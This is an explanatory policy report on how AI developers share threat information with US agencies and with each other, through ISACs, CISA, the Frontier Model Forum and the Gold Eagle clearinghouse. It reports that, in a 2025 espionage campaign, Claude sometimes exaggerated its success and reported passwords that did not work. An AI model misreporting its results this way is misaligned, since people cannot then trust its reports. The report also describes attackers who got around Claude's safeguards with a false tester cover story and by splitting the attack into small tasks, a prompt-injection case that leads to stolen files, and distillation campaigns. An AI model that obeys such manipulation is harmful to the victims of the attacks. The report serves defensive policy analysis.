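An AI developer with a defense contract qualifies for these services, and the center houses the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. On December 8, 2026, the agency said it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and people. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the statement appeared to respond to news stories that AI developers had paused cryptography research under pressure from the NSA. The agency denied that it was slowing technology down. The dispute shows why a developer might hesitate to confide in the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.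 A developer that shares details to improve its defenses could also reveal research that the agency would like to restrict.

### The Defense Department's exchange

The Defense Department also runs a program through its Cyber Crime Center (DC3) to exchange threat information with its contractors. In 2024 the department opened the program to all contractors that run an unclassified system holding certain sensitive defense information (Department of Defense, 2024). Members sign an agreement with the government and spend a few hundred dollars on a digital certificate for encrypted email. Those that meet further requirements can receive classified information. In May 2026 the program had 1,300 member companies and was recruiting again after briefly pausing admissions (Host, 2026, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

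Defense contractors in a voluntary program send suspicious files and descriptions of attacks to the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3). Its analysts combine these with intelligence from other sources and warn the other members without naming the company that reported the attack. Members receive reports on particular hacking groups, urgent alerts and a weekly list of indicators for their security software. DC3 handles the incident reports that many defense contracts require, so members also benefit from what other contractors must disclose.

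In 2025 the exchange produced 1,296 reports and similar products and 170,503 usable indicators, according to DC3 (2025). The number of indicators is tiny next to the AIS total, but the exchange's director, Terry Kalka, told Host that up to 95% of its threat data is not available from commercial sources. That figure reflects how rare the data is, not how many attacks it prevents. DC3 has begun building an automated feed to send indicators out faster.

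The program's rules fit AI developers badly. The federal regulation, eCFR's *DoD's DIB CS Program*, normally lets a member use the government's information only on US-based systems that handle defense information or support critical military operations. The member may share it only with employees who need it and are US citizens, and may not build it into products or services, with a narrow exception for approved security contractors.

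Suppose DC3 tells a developer which accounts a foreign hacking group uses. The developer could watch for them on the systems it uses for defense work, but on a plain reading, the rule would bar it from adding them to the misuse filter on its public chatbot, where the group is more likely to appear. The government can approve some exceptions in writing, such as sharing with a noncitizen employee, but asking takes time.

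### The FBI's partnerships

The FBI relies more on personal contact. Its InfraGard program admits individuals from companies and other organizations after the bureau vets them, and its Domestic Security Alliance Council brings together the security chiefs of large companies. Members get briefings and alerts, and get to know agents they can call when something goes wrong. Neither program requires a defense contract, so both are open to more AI developers than the military channels are.

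A company under attack can also invite FBI technical teams in to help, as telephone companies did against Salt Typhoon. The FBI can use what it learns in a criminal investigation, which a company cannot get from a feed or an industry group.

### The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people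 chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organizations and worked with authorities it did not name. Its published report contains no internet addresses or file hashes, but an AI developer in this position would normally have some technical evidence to share.

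A STIX record could hold the IP addresses from which the hackers connected to Claude, the addresses of any servers they used to receive signals from the systems they attacked, and the email addresses behind the banned accounts. A company could load the first two into its firewall the same day. Other AI developers could use the email addresses to check whether the same people had signed up with them. All of these go out of date quickly, because a state-backed group can rent new servers and open new accounts.

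Malicious files are often the most useful evidence in an espionage case, but they would have helped less in this one because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. If Anthropic had shared the hash of a common network scanner, recipients' systems would have flagged their own testers. The group's custom work was mainly the software that connected Claude to these tools. If that software stayed on the hackers' own machines, victims had no copy to detect.

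The more distinctive findings were about how the hackers used Claude. They persuaded it to help by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing defenses. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, sustaining several operations a second, faster than any human team could have typed. Claude read far more data than it wrote, a sign that it was sorting through stolen files. It sometimes exaggerated its success or reported finding passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

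A STIX record can include a written description of all this, but a firewall cannot search for a false cover story, because the hackers' prompts went to Anthropic and never crossed the victims' networks. A victim might notice an intruder working faster than a human could, but only another AI developer could look for the same pattern of prompts in its own records. Even then, a match would be uncertain, because real security testers also tell Claude that they are testing defenses, and many programmers now run AI agents that send requests very quickly.

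AIS is also a poor way to reach the right readers. It has no collections for individual industries, so Anthropic would have sent its description to about a hundred participants, most of which could have done little with it. The law is a smaller obstacle, because the 2015 Act may cover jailbreaks like these. However, CNAS notes that Homeland Security's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI, and argues that companies cannot be sure which AI-related information the Act protects.

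The closed channels suit this kind of evidence better, because people read what companies send. An NSA analyst could compare the hackers' methods and choice of targets with foreign intelligence, and perhaps tell Anthropic what else the group was doing. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and the analyst can't search OpenAI's or Google's records for similar prompts. To find out whether the group also used their models, those companies would have to be told about the pattern and look for it themselves.

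Anthropic says it notified unnamed "industry partners". Everyone else learned how the hackers had fooled Claude when the company published its report in November 2025, about two months after it discovered the campaign. Anthropic has continued to publish such reports, and the one from September 2026 covers far more activity. In it, Anthropic gives labels to 37 groups or operations. A security team at another developer has to read a report like that and work out for itself what to look for.

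## Industry groups, joint planning and the proposed AI center

Since 1999, banks have had a private group that collects warnings about cyberattacks from its members, checks them and passes them on, so a bank can learn of an attack on a competitor before a report is published. Many other industries have similar groups, and CISA runs a planning body in which its staff work directly with technology companies. AI developers can use some of these channels, but they were not designed for sharing information about jailbreaks. Six developers have made their own arrangement. The federal government proposed an information-sharing center for AI in July 2025 but has not announced its opening.

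### How an ISAC works

Companies in an industry usually run their own information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Technology companies joined together in 2001 to create the IT-ISAC, and banks have the FS-ISAC, for financial services. Water utilities also have an ISAC, and the MS-ISAC serves state and local governments.

To join, a company typically has to show that it works in the industry, agree to keep other members' information confidential and pay annual dues, which tend to rise with company size. The dues pay for analysts, a secure website and meetings where security staff get to know one another. They also reduce free riding a little, since companies that don't pay don't get members' reports, but a member can still receive all the reports without ever disclosing an attack of its own.

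Suppose the bank that found the malicious server reports it to the FS-ISAC. An analyst can call the bank to ask what the program did, and check whether the server also hosts legitimate websites that other members would not want to block. The analyst then sends members the server's address without naming the bank. If two more banks report the same server, the analyst can tell members that the reports are independent, because the analyst knows who sent them. A company that receives two anonymous records through CISA's automated feed cannot tell whether they came from different sources.

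ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol to control who can see the information they share. WaterISAC, the water industry's center, labeled its bulletin *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) "clear", which means anyone may pass it on. An analyst would be more likely to mark a warning about an attack in progress "amber", so that members can defend themselves without alerting the attackers.

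An ISAC can also send its members' reports to CISA or to its sector's lead agency, which for banks is the Treasury, and agencies can send warnings back. According to IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, trusted processes already exist for sharing sensitive intelligence in both directions. ISACs also exchange reports with each other through the National Council of ISACs, so a water utility can learn about an attack method first seen at a bank.

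An AI developer is an information technology company, so the IT-ISAC is the natural industry group for it to join. The center has dedicated forums for AI-related threats. If someone emailed a developer's researchers an infected attachment, the developer could report it to the center like any other member. A report of a new way to get past a model's safeguards would be useful to fewer members, because most technology companies don't train advanced models and have no logs to search for it.

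OpenAI is already working with a different center. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that houses the MS-ISAC, announced a pilot in September in which state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses, decide which matter most and fix them. This could help a town with one computer technician a lot. But OpenAI is supplying tools and training, and the announcement includes no plan for it to report attacks on its models or their misuse to the center's members.

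### CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan with companies before a crisis and work with them during one. CISA runs the Collaborative, which includes companies from many industries, other federal agencies and foreign partners. An ISAC's members, by contrast, usually come from a single industry and run the center themselves. Cloud, network and security companies are especially useful members of the Collaborative because they see attacks on thousands of customers and can often block an attack for all of them at once. Taking part is voluntary, and a company can ask to join by email.

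In 2024 the Collaborative ran two AI tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through invented crises without touching real systems. Microsoft hosted one, and Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, hosted the other. In total, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part.

The organizers wanted to learn about problems that ordinary cybersecurity exercises miss. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that participants examined how companies would respond to an AI incident that unfolds in stages, and what they and the government would need from each other. In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for handling such incidents. CISA published the final version, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook,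 on January 14, 2025.

### From an incident to a warning

The playbook tells members of the Collaborative how to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Suppose hackers hide instructions in a web page. A developer's AI agent reads the page while doing research for a customer, obeys the instructions and sends the customer's private files to an outside server.

CISA urges members to build the playbook into their own incident procedures, which lets them decide in advance who will contact the agency and what their lawyers will allow them to send.

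The developer then describes what happened. The playbook has a checklist for this (Smith 2025, *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*). A useful report would cover how and when the staff noticed the theft, which versions of the agent followed the instructions, what the hidden text looked like and where the files went. The developer could add a defense, such as a filter that detects the text.

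The playbook also describes the legal protections and reporting routes that the developer has to consider before sending the report. The server's address and the hidden text should qualify as threat indicators under the 2015 Act. To get immunity from lawsuits, the developer still has to remove the customer's name and send the report to the right inbox. It can also mark the report to limit how widely CISA shares it.

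CISA can then compare the report with others, ask the developer questions, warn other members or publish an alert. Another company might recognize the server and supply a list of related addresses. None of this is guaranteed. CISA says the playbook explains the actions the agency "may take", and because the process is voluntary, the developer has no right to an answer.

This process suits the case of the stolen files because somebody attacked a working product. It does not obviously cover a finding that an unreleased model can break into a hardened network, because that model did what the testers asked.

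CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. Jen Easterly, the director who made that promise, left office six days after the playbook's publication, when the administration changed.

### Why officials and companies meet in private

Companies sometimes need to advise the government as a group. For example, electric utilities might agree that they cannot quickly patch a common type of control equipment, and recommend another way to protect it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires a group that gives an agency joint advice to announce its meetings, open them to the public, balance its membership and keep public records. An attacker could attend a meeting and learn which equipment to target.

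Congress let the Department of Homeland Security exempt some advisory committees from these rules. In 2006 the department used that power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). CIPAC covered the councils that represented 16 sectors, such as energy and water, in their dealings with the government. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee explains that the exemption let the councils meet privately at short notice and pick members for their expertise. It did not exempt their records from the Freedom of Information Act, though many people assumed it did.

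The open-meeting rules matter much less when a company sends CISA a malicious address, because the company is not giving advice as part of a committee. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and the NSA's collaboration center could therefore continue without CIPAC.

DHS published its *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* in November 2024. Less than four months later, Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, abolished the council. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that it was one of several advisory bodies from earlier administrations that her department dismantled, and that infrastructure operators felt blindsided. An unnamed source in Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) said that CISA planned to roll out a replacement within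 the next quarter, but it took more than fifteen months.

The oil and natural gas industry withheld its cyber working group's findings until the department could restore legal protections, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. This is a more concrete loss than the hesitation Michael Daniel suspected during the lapses of the 2015 Act.

The two problems overlapped, however. In January 2026, Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections had been critical to open dialogue, CyberScoop reported. But CIPAC's exemption was from open-meeting rules. Immunity from lawsuits over shared threat information comes from the 2015 Act, which had lapsed the previous autumn and was about to lapse again. Companies had reason to doubt both protections, so it is hard to say how much of their silence was due to the end of CIPAC.

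### What ANCHOR-CI offers

The replacement arrived on July 1, 2026. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) has the same exemption from the open-meeting law. Its meetings are closed, but AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* notes that agendas must be public. The council will run for two years unless the secretary of homeland security extends it, according to ExecutiveGov.

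CIPAC divided companies by sector, which suited problems such as drinking water safety but not a flaw in cloud software that hospitals, pipelines and banks all use. ANCHOR-CI keeps the sector councils and adds three types: cross-sector councils for threats that affect many industries, industry councils for groups of companies that do not fit neatly into one sector, and regional councils. The former CISA employee writing in CyberScoop suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council.

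Such a council could bring AI developers into information sharing with the government. AI is not one of the 16 sectors, so developers have had no council of their own. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, points out in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors. The article also describes a proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to make AI its own sector, led by CISA. Hayden expects agencies to fight over who would lead it, as they did when the space industry wanted the same status.

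The director can also approve or remove any member of a sector council. This could bring in newcomers whom the old councils kept out, since those councils set their own admission rules and some had stagnant memberships. But this power also lets the government choose who advises it, and a company that expects to criticize CISA may worry about losing its seat. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, thinks it is still unclear whether the new system will improve on the old one.

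### A smaller CISA

CISA needs staff to work with companies that want to share information. The agency lost roughly a third of its workforce between the beginning of 2025 and May 2026 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). President Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, about a quarter of the staff. Yet the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, had recently told employees that it planned to hire more than 300 people.

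An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and was not among the agencies that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Another source described CISA's role in the government's response to the new models as "at the table, not in the game".

CISA's own actions also suggest that it is short of staff. It closed its classified channel partly because of the staff time it took, and in October it began a yearlong review of its services. Anonymous sources in an industry that wants a stronger CISA may exaggerate the shortage, and some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts.

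CISA's rebuilding could also change its relations with industry. The agency is looking for general infrastructure experts in place of advisers who specialize in one sector, and Andersen told reporters in September that it needed people who could "pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists may suit AI, which affects every sector, but they will take longer to get to know a utility's security chief well enough to be called at midnight.

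CISA has not regained a central role in AI policy either. The White House announced an AI task force in the autumn without giving CISA a visible part in it. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that the group could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators as a result. As of early November, CISA still had no permanent director or nominee, and *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reported that the legal time limit on Andersen's acting role was running out.

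### The federal plan for an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. It would probably help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, so agencies could warn infrastructure operators about new malicious software or weaknesses in AI models.

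That October, a private organization at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida launched a body separate from the federal project but also called the AI-ISAC, as announced in EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

On February 3, 2026, Andersen, then CISA's top cybersecurity official, told an industry conference in Washington that there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the center and that a memo with several options was making its way through the government. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Andersen knew of no launch date. The officials were trying to balance government and industry leadership and to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. They hoped to design the center well enough that companies would not feel a need to start a "separate, parallel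 group" later.

Ten months later, the government has not announced the center's launch, and other groups are doing parts of its work. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, opened in July. It brings AI developers together with companies that provide essential services (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group backed by Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The exchange looks a lot like the parallel group that Andersen wanted to avoid.

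### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support, is the most direct channel between AI developers and predates the federal plan. It has had a mandate to build secure ways of sharing safety information since its launch in July 2023, and in March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members in May 2026.

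The agreement covers information about:

- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks or the effects of poisoned training data
- threats to the models, including who is trying to gain access to them or manipulate them, and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously

The last item is unusual because a model's abilities don't fit well into the 2015 Act or CISA's playbook. Under this agreement, a developer could warn the others if it finds that its new model can carry out an attack no earlier model could, and they could test their own models for the same ability.

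Members may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes. One company could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to test its own model or to generate synthetic training examples that close a known gap in its safeguards, but not to make its model a better product. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, although Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, still see a need for legislation on the antitrust question.

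Under the agreement, Anthropic could have privately described to OpenAI and Google the hackers' methods in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Some of the unnamed partners that Anthropic notified may have heard about the campaign this way.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. The Forum had also used this material to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a defender or an attacker. By May, it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

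That is encouraging, but it is the Forum's assessment of its own work, and neither publication gives the number of reports or describes a particular fix. The public knows that one contributor supplied most of the indicators in CISA's automated feed because an inspector general has audited the feed for years. People outside the Forum would not know if one company were supplying most of the jailbreaks shared there.

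The May membership list did not include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developers. The agreement focuses on the AI models themselves and mostly excludes flaws that models find in other companies' software. Members currently exchange information under the agreement only with each other, but the Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies and is exploring ways to include government. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a hearing in June that they had joined because information would need to reach "the broader public and policy community" (Meserole 2026).

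The Frontier Model Forum has a reason to be careful about including government officials. In its May brief, the Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. A member might hesitate to describe a serious jailbreak in front of a regulator.

### A new center or the existing ones

The IT-ISAC opposed the federal plan soon after the Action Plan came out. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or customized malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats to its members together and tell them which matter most. If the government has intelligence about attacks that use AI, it can share that with existing ISACs today.

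The IT-ISAC has an interest in protecting its own role, but it is right about most attacks that use AI. Bank employees need the same warning about a phishing email whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. The FS-ISAC already knows which banks to tell and how those banks operate. A new center would give the banks' security staff another source of alerts to read.

The argument is weaker when attackers target an AI model. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Many companies legitimately distill their own models. According to the advisory, six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had used millions of requests to extract the capabilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

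The Chinese companies spread their requests across many providers so that none would see the whole campaign. They also bought access through resellers, some of which automatically hid information about the user. Anthropic might see a few thousand odd requests from one reseller and OpenAI a few thousand from another, and neither set would look alarming until someone combined them. A bank could not use this information, so the IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing does not work here. The agencies' public warning came almost two years after the campaigns began, though they may have alerted the developers privately much earlier.

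These campaigns also show why a developer might want more legal certainty than the existing centers can offer. The agencies describe the distillation as a violation of the developers' terms, which may not be enough by itself to bring it under the 2015 Act. They also describe it as unauthorized access that evaded safeguards, which supports a good argument that the Act covers it, though a cautious lawyer could still hesitate to rely on that argument.

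In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman makes a broader case for a new body, using a dispute from June 2026 as her main example. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not work in general. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along.

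Hersman wants an "AI threat fusion center" where government and AI companies would routinely work on such questions together. Hersman expects the next dispute to be about biology, where incidents are rare, much of what the government knows about hostile groups is classified, and the government has no established channel to AI developers. An existing ISAC could hardly fill that gap, because its members join to protect their computer networks. Hersman also cites similar ideas from other policy groups, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which proposes one federal office to collect information about AI risks.

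A federal center would be a waste of money if it repeated the IT-ISAC's warnings about AI-written phishing. A center where a developer's staff and government analysts could examine the same jailbreak might have settled the June dispute in less than eighteen days. But developers would have to share their jailbreaks with the government that had just ordered two models offline because of a jailbreak.

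## Reporting software flaws found by AI

When an AI model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the people who can fix it most need to know. Security researchers have a standard way of telling them, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which AI developers already use. But people have to check each report, and by November 2026 Anthropic's models alone had found nearly 38,000 suspected flaws. In July the federal government opened a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to help sort such reports.

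### From discovery to patch

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to use the flaw before a fix exists. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act on the report.

Suppose an AI developer's model finds a flaw in a free program that unpacks compressed files. The flaw lets an attacker take over any computer that uses the program to open a specially built file. The developer's staff first check that the flaw is real, ideally by making a file that triggers it. They send the file and an explanation to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write a patch, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. Hospitals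 and banks that use the program still have to install the new version. Until they do, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and use it against them.

The finder of a flaw can ask a coordinator for help if the program's maintainers don't reply. A coordinator can also help when dozens of companies have built the program into their own products, such as hospital scanners, and announcing a fix for one product would expose the others. One of the main coordinators is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organization. The institute runs the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a secure website where the finder, the coordinators and the affected companies can discuss a case in private.

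CISA sponsors VINCE and uses it for its own disclosure program, which also covers flaws in AI systems. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes five steps: the agency collects reports, assesses them with the vendor, works with the vendor on a fix, gives users time to install it and then publishes the flaw. Those who find flaws can stay anonymous. If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, even if no patch exists.

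Analysts do much of the work of handling a reported flaw. According to slides in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), analysts on a team that supports CISA search existing CVE entries and old cases to make sure the flaw is new, put the researcher in touch with the vendor and ask the vendor to confirm the claim. If necessary, a laboratory assesses how much damage the flaw could do.

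Anthropic follows a similar process for the open-source software it scans. Outside security firms check what Claude finds. Maintainers then get private notice and time to issue a fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The company also keeps a public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report, showing only a hash for each until it publishes the details. It plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027 for its most serious findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A short deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models could soon find the same flaws, but it gives overworked maintainers less time to fix them.

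### How Gold Eagle handles a report

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning so that participants would not all search the same software, find and confirm flaws, and help get the most important patches written and distributed. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on July 14 and said it had already begun taking in and ranking flaws.

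The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. CISA said in August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

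CISA's August 14 fact sheet describes Gold Eagle more modestly than the launch announcement did, calling it "a software capability" for taking in reports of flaws found with AI, checking them and removing duplicates. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Traditional reports are still meant to go directly to VINCE. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements the work of companies and volunteers and does not replace it.

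Suppose the AI developer sends Gold Eagle its report on the unpacking program, along with hundreds of others. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute, which helped build the intake platform, told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyze and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC for possible disclosure. If a second developer's model has found the same flaw, the software should spot the match, so the maintainers read only one report.

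Gold Eagle is also supposed to prevent this kind of duplication earlier, by coordinating who scans what. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, expects little from this. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination "only works on the people inside the tent" and that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Moussouris thought it would be more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

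The next step is to rank the flaws. A White House official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers would decide which flaws matter most and work on fixing them. The unpacking flaw might rank high if many hospitals use the program and the government knows that a foreign group is targeting hospitals, which the developer could not learn from the code. However, Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that no single patching order from a central body can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. CISA has published four criteria for ranking security updates, and Moussouris says that at least two of them depend on which organization is applying them.

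Once the report becomes a case in VINCE, it goes through the usual steps of private discussion, patching and publication. The clearinghouse is then meant to get the fix to those who need it. If a hospital can't update a scanner without the manufacturer's help, the clearinghouse could suggest another way to reduce the risk, such as taking the scanner off the main network. At launch, officials were still building a system to distribute information about flaws without leaking it.

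Gold Eagle cannot make software maintainers write a patch or make hospitals install it. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws, but those orders generally do not bind companies. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other questions the announcement left open, including how long findings stay within the program, what participants must commit to, and whether a software company that learns of a flaw through the program may warn its own customers. An AI developer would want answers before submitting its findings, since it might have its own publication deadline or customers who use the software.

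The government does not appear to have published any results since then, including how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many duplicates it has removed or how many patches it has sped up. Moussouris had advised the government to record, before Gold Eagle started, how quickly organizations fixed flaws, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it helped.

### The dispute over the clearinghouse

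Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, which secures AI-written code, rejects the whole project. "There's no need for the government to step in here," Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive, because private companies are already doing the job well. Stamos would rather hire more staff at CISA, which Congress made responsible for raising awareness of vulnerabilities, and rebuild the agency's relationships with industry. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also asked why the government had not given existing programs more resources instead.

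Gold Eagle duplicates less than this criticism suggests, because it sends its cases to VINCE and CERT/CC. A stronger criticism is that the new software has not come with enough staff. Moussouris said that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts to run a program of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review.

CISA has also been changing its own vulnerability work. In September it ended its weekly vulnerability roundups as it shifted toward helping companies decide which flaws to fix first (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). A month later, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving. One departure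 proves little, but it adds to the losses from the agency's staff cuts, and researchers and vendors are more willing to share an unpatched flaw with someone they know.

Moussouris objects to the Treasury's leadership for the same reason. Researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Choosing the Treasury makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos Preview and the Treasury is the lead agency for their security. But banks mostly use the software in question, and the people who have to fix it include volunteer maintainers who have probably never dealt with the Treasury.

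A clearinghouse full of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers. Moussouris asks why a hacker would attack a thousand organizations separately when one break-in could expose all their flaws. Anthropic reduces this risk in its public ledger by publishing hashes instead of details. Gold Eagle can't work from hashes, because its staff and software need the details to confirm a flaw and recognize duplicates. It could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting reports that don't qualify and storing the most serious ones separately, but the government has said little about how it protects the data.

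The private sector has started three efforts of its own. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, created Akrites to coordinate disclosure. Chainguard, a software security company, created Athena to organize findings. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, which sells fixes. Moussouris says Gold Eagle partly overlaps with each of them, so an AI developer that finds a new flaw now has more places to report it, and maintainers may hear about the same flaw from several of these efforts.

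Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, hopes they can all work together and expects a flowchart that shows finders "who you tell in what order". Lorenc doubts that anyone will go to Gold Eagle first, but thinks people will use it when a flaw needs national coordination. The unpacking program could be such a case, because its maintainers have no list of the hospitals and banks that depend on it. Lorenc also thinks the government has a "really important role" in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it.

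The government argues that attackers will soon have the same models, so defenders shouldn't waste time scanning the same code twice or fixing flaws in the wrong order. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, adds that small towns and utilities often can't find flaws themselves. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, he argues that sharing through Gold Eagle could "level the playing field". Even Moussouris sees value in a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach maintainers and sends fixes to everyone affected, provided the government runs it well.

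Participation will also depend on legal protection. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO that companies have few details about what would protect them if they reported a flaw that has no fix yet. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the 2015 Act made the Gold Eagle clearinghouse possible, and that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. Congress keeps renewing the Act for a few months at a time. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advises clients who are unsure whether the Act covers them to look for other protection, such as the contract terms for taking part.

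### Where the reports pile up

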